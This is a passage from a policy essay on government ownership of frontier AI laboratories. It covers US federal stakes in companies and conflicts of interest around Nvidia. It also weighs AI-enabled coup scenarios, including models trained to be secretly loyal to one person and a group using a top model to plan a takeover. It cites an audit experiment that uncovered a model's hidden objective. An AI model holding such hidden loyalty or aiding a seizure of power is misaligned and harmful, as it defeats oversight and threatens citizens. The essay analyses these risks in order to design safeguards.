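The American state is already a large shareholder, though its portfolio was not designed for democratic control. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute late in 2026. Mint, which counts deals rather than companies, lists 43 worth around $30 billion, including 14 in semiconductors and at least 16 in metals and other materials. Congress authorised the government's investments in banks during the 2008 crisis, but according to DeHaven, the Trump administration made these investments without congressional approval. Many of them rest on untested legal authority, and no single official manages the whole portfolio.

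Nvidia shows how the government's roles can conflict. The Commerce Department decides which chips Nvidia may export, and the Department of Energy is a customer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A year later, according to CBS News, he was considering a government stake in the company. If the government took a stake, an official who thought a chip too dangerous to export would be arguing against a sale that would raise the value of the government's shares. Trump also personally holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently and denies any conflict of interest.

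None of this proves that the government's stakes have changed a regulatory decision. Democrats in Congress plan to investigate, and their findings would be better evidence than exists now. But companies may adapt even if nobody pressures them. American Action Forum fears that suppliers would compete on their relationship with the White House instead of their products, and that private directors would vote the government's way to avoid retaliation. A company that depends on export licences and federal contracts has good reason to go along with the government, whatever the size of the government's stake.

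### A state with its own frontier AI

The most serious objection to public ownership is that a government could use the laboratory against its own citizens or political rivals. Anyone who wants to seize power, or to keep it after losing an election, has so far needed soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI could do these people's work, which would remove this protection against tyranny.

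The three describe several ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey him. Someone inside the laboratory could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and that loyalty could survive in every copy the army and the civil service use. Or a small group could keep the most powerful model to itself and use it to plan a takeover or break into its opponents' computers.

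Public ownership makes these dangers worse in one respect, because the person who commands the army could also command the laboratory. Today they are under separate control, so Anthropic could refuse to let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance. If the laboratory were public, the government could immediately fire a director who refused.

Surveillance and censorship could also come much sooner than a coup, since they do not require AI that can replace an army. In the 1960s the FBI needed agents and hidden microphones to spy on Martin Luther King. A government with a cheap, capable model could search the messages of millions of people for signs of disloyalty. Sacks, although he worked for Trump, has warned of "Orwellian" AI that distorts its answers to suit the people in power.

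Private ownership has similar dangers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company could develop cyberweapons and intelligence tools for internal use that rival a state's, without a state's democratic checks. A small group inside the company could then attempt a coup, or the government could grow so dependent on the company that power passed to the company without anyone planning it. However, the company would start without an army, and a government that noticed in time could raid its offices, whereas no higher authority could raid a government's own laboratory if the government misused it.

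The strength of the objection depends on the country and on how capable the models become. It is weaker in a country with strong courts and a free press than in one where the president already ignores both. But a laboratory lasts longer than a government, so its designers have to plan for the worst president who might take office while it exists.

### Safeguards, secrecy and speed

Non-voting shares are the simplest safeguard. Similarly, the pension plan for American federal employees invests hundreds of billions of dollars in shares, but the law forbids its board to vote them. Norway lets its oil fund vote but limits it to 10% of the votes in any listed company. The fund also invests only abroad, which may matter more than the limit. The Norwegian state therefore does not regulate most of the companies it partly owns, whereas an American AI fund would own companies that its own government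 regulates.

However, if the public held 10% of the shares without votes, it would have no more say than it has now on any of the five tests. These limits also would not do much to restrain a determined president, who can use export rules, contracts or a golden share like the one at U.S. Steel.

Requiring several people to approve each major decision would keep more of the control but spread it out. No one person could start a large training run, copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards. Each step might need the agreement of the laboratory's director, a judge and an inspector who answers to Congress. After *Slaughter*, the inspector could not easily belong to the executive branch, but Democracy Docket notes that Roberts left Congress free to create independent agencies to help with its own functions. A 2023 bill in the U.S. Congress would have put an AI commission in the legislative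 branch, with ten members chosen by each party. Such a body could inspect and report, but it probably could not hold a veto over the laboratory, so the judge would have to hold it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an official whom it can remove.

The laboratory could also publish the rules its models must follow, including a rule to refuse help with unlawful surveillance or overturning an election. Outsiders would then have to test whether the models obey. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Inspectors therefore have some chance of finding a secret loyalty in a model, but only if they have similar access to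 its weights and training data.

Secrecy is the greatest threat to all these arrangements. The United States already divides control over spying among the three branches of government. Since 1978 a special court has had to approve national-security surveillance inside the country, and committees of Congress oversee the agencies. By the end of 2012 the court had approved nearly 34,000 requests and rejected about a dozen. From 2006 it also allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public found out only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the documents, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never permitted the programme. All three branches had taken part in secret, and the judges had heard only the government's side. A public laboratory with a classified wing could fail in the same way, and published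 rules would not help if the version of the model for the intelligence agencies followed different ones.

Three keyholders would usually have time to approve a large training run or a release, because a run takes months and a release can usually wait a few weeks. An attack by another country's AI might leave only minutes, so the laboratory would need an exception for such cases. Exceptions tend to grow, as the War Powers Resolution of 1973 shows. It gives presidents 60 days to use force before they need approval from Congress. In 2011 President Obama's lawyers argued that bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities", and the bombing continued past the limit.

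A president could also use the safeguards to take control. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders who feared a coup might install their own allies to supervise the laboratories. It would be much harder to object to those allies if they were appointed as safety inspectors.

For now, staff are probably a better protection than any of these rules, because a laboratory needs hundreds of skilled people who can resign, leak or refuse. That protection weakens as models take over more of the work. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a future director who wanted to train a disloyal model might need to persuade only a handful of colleagues.
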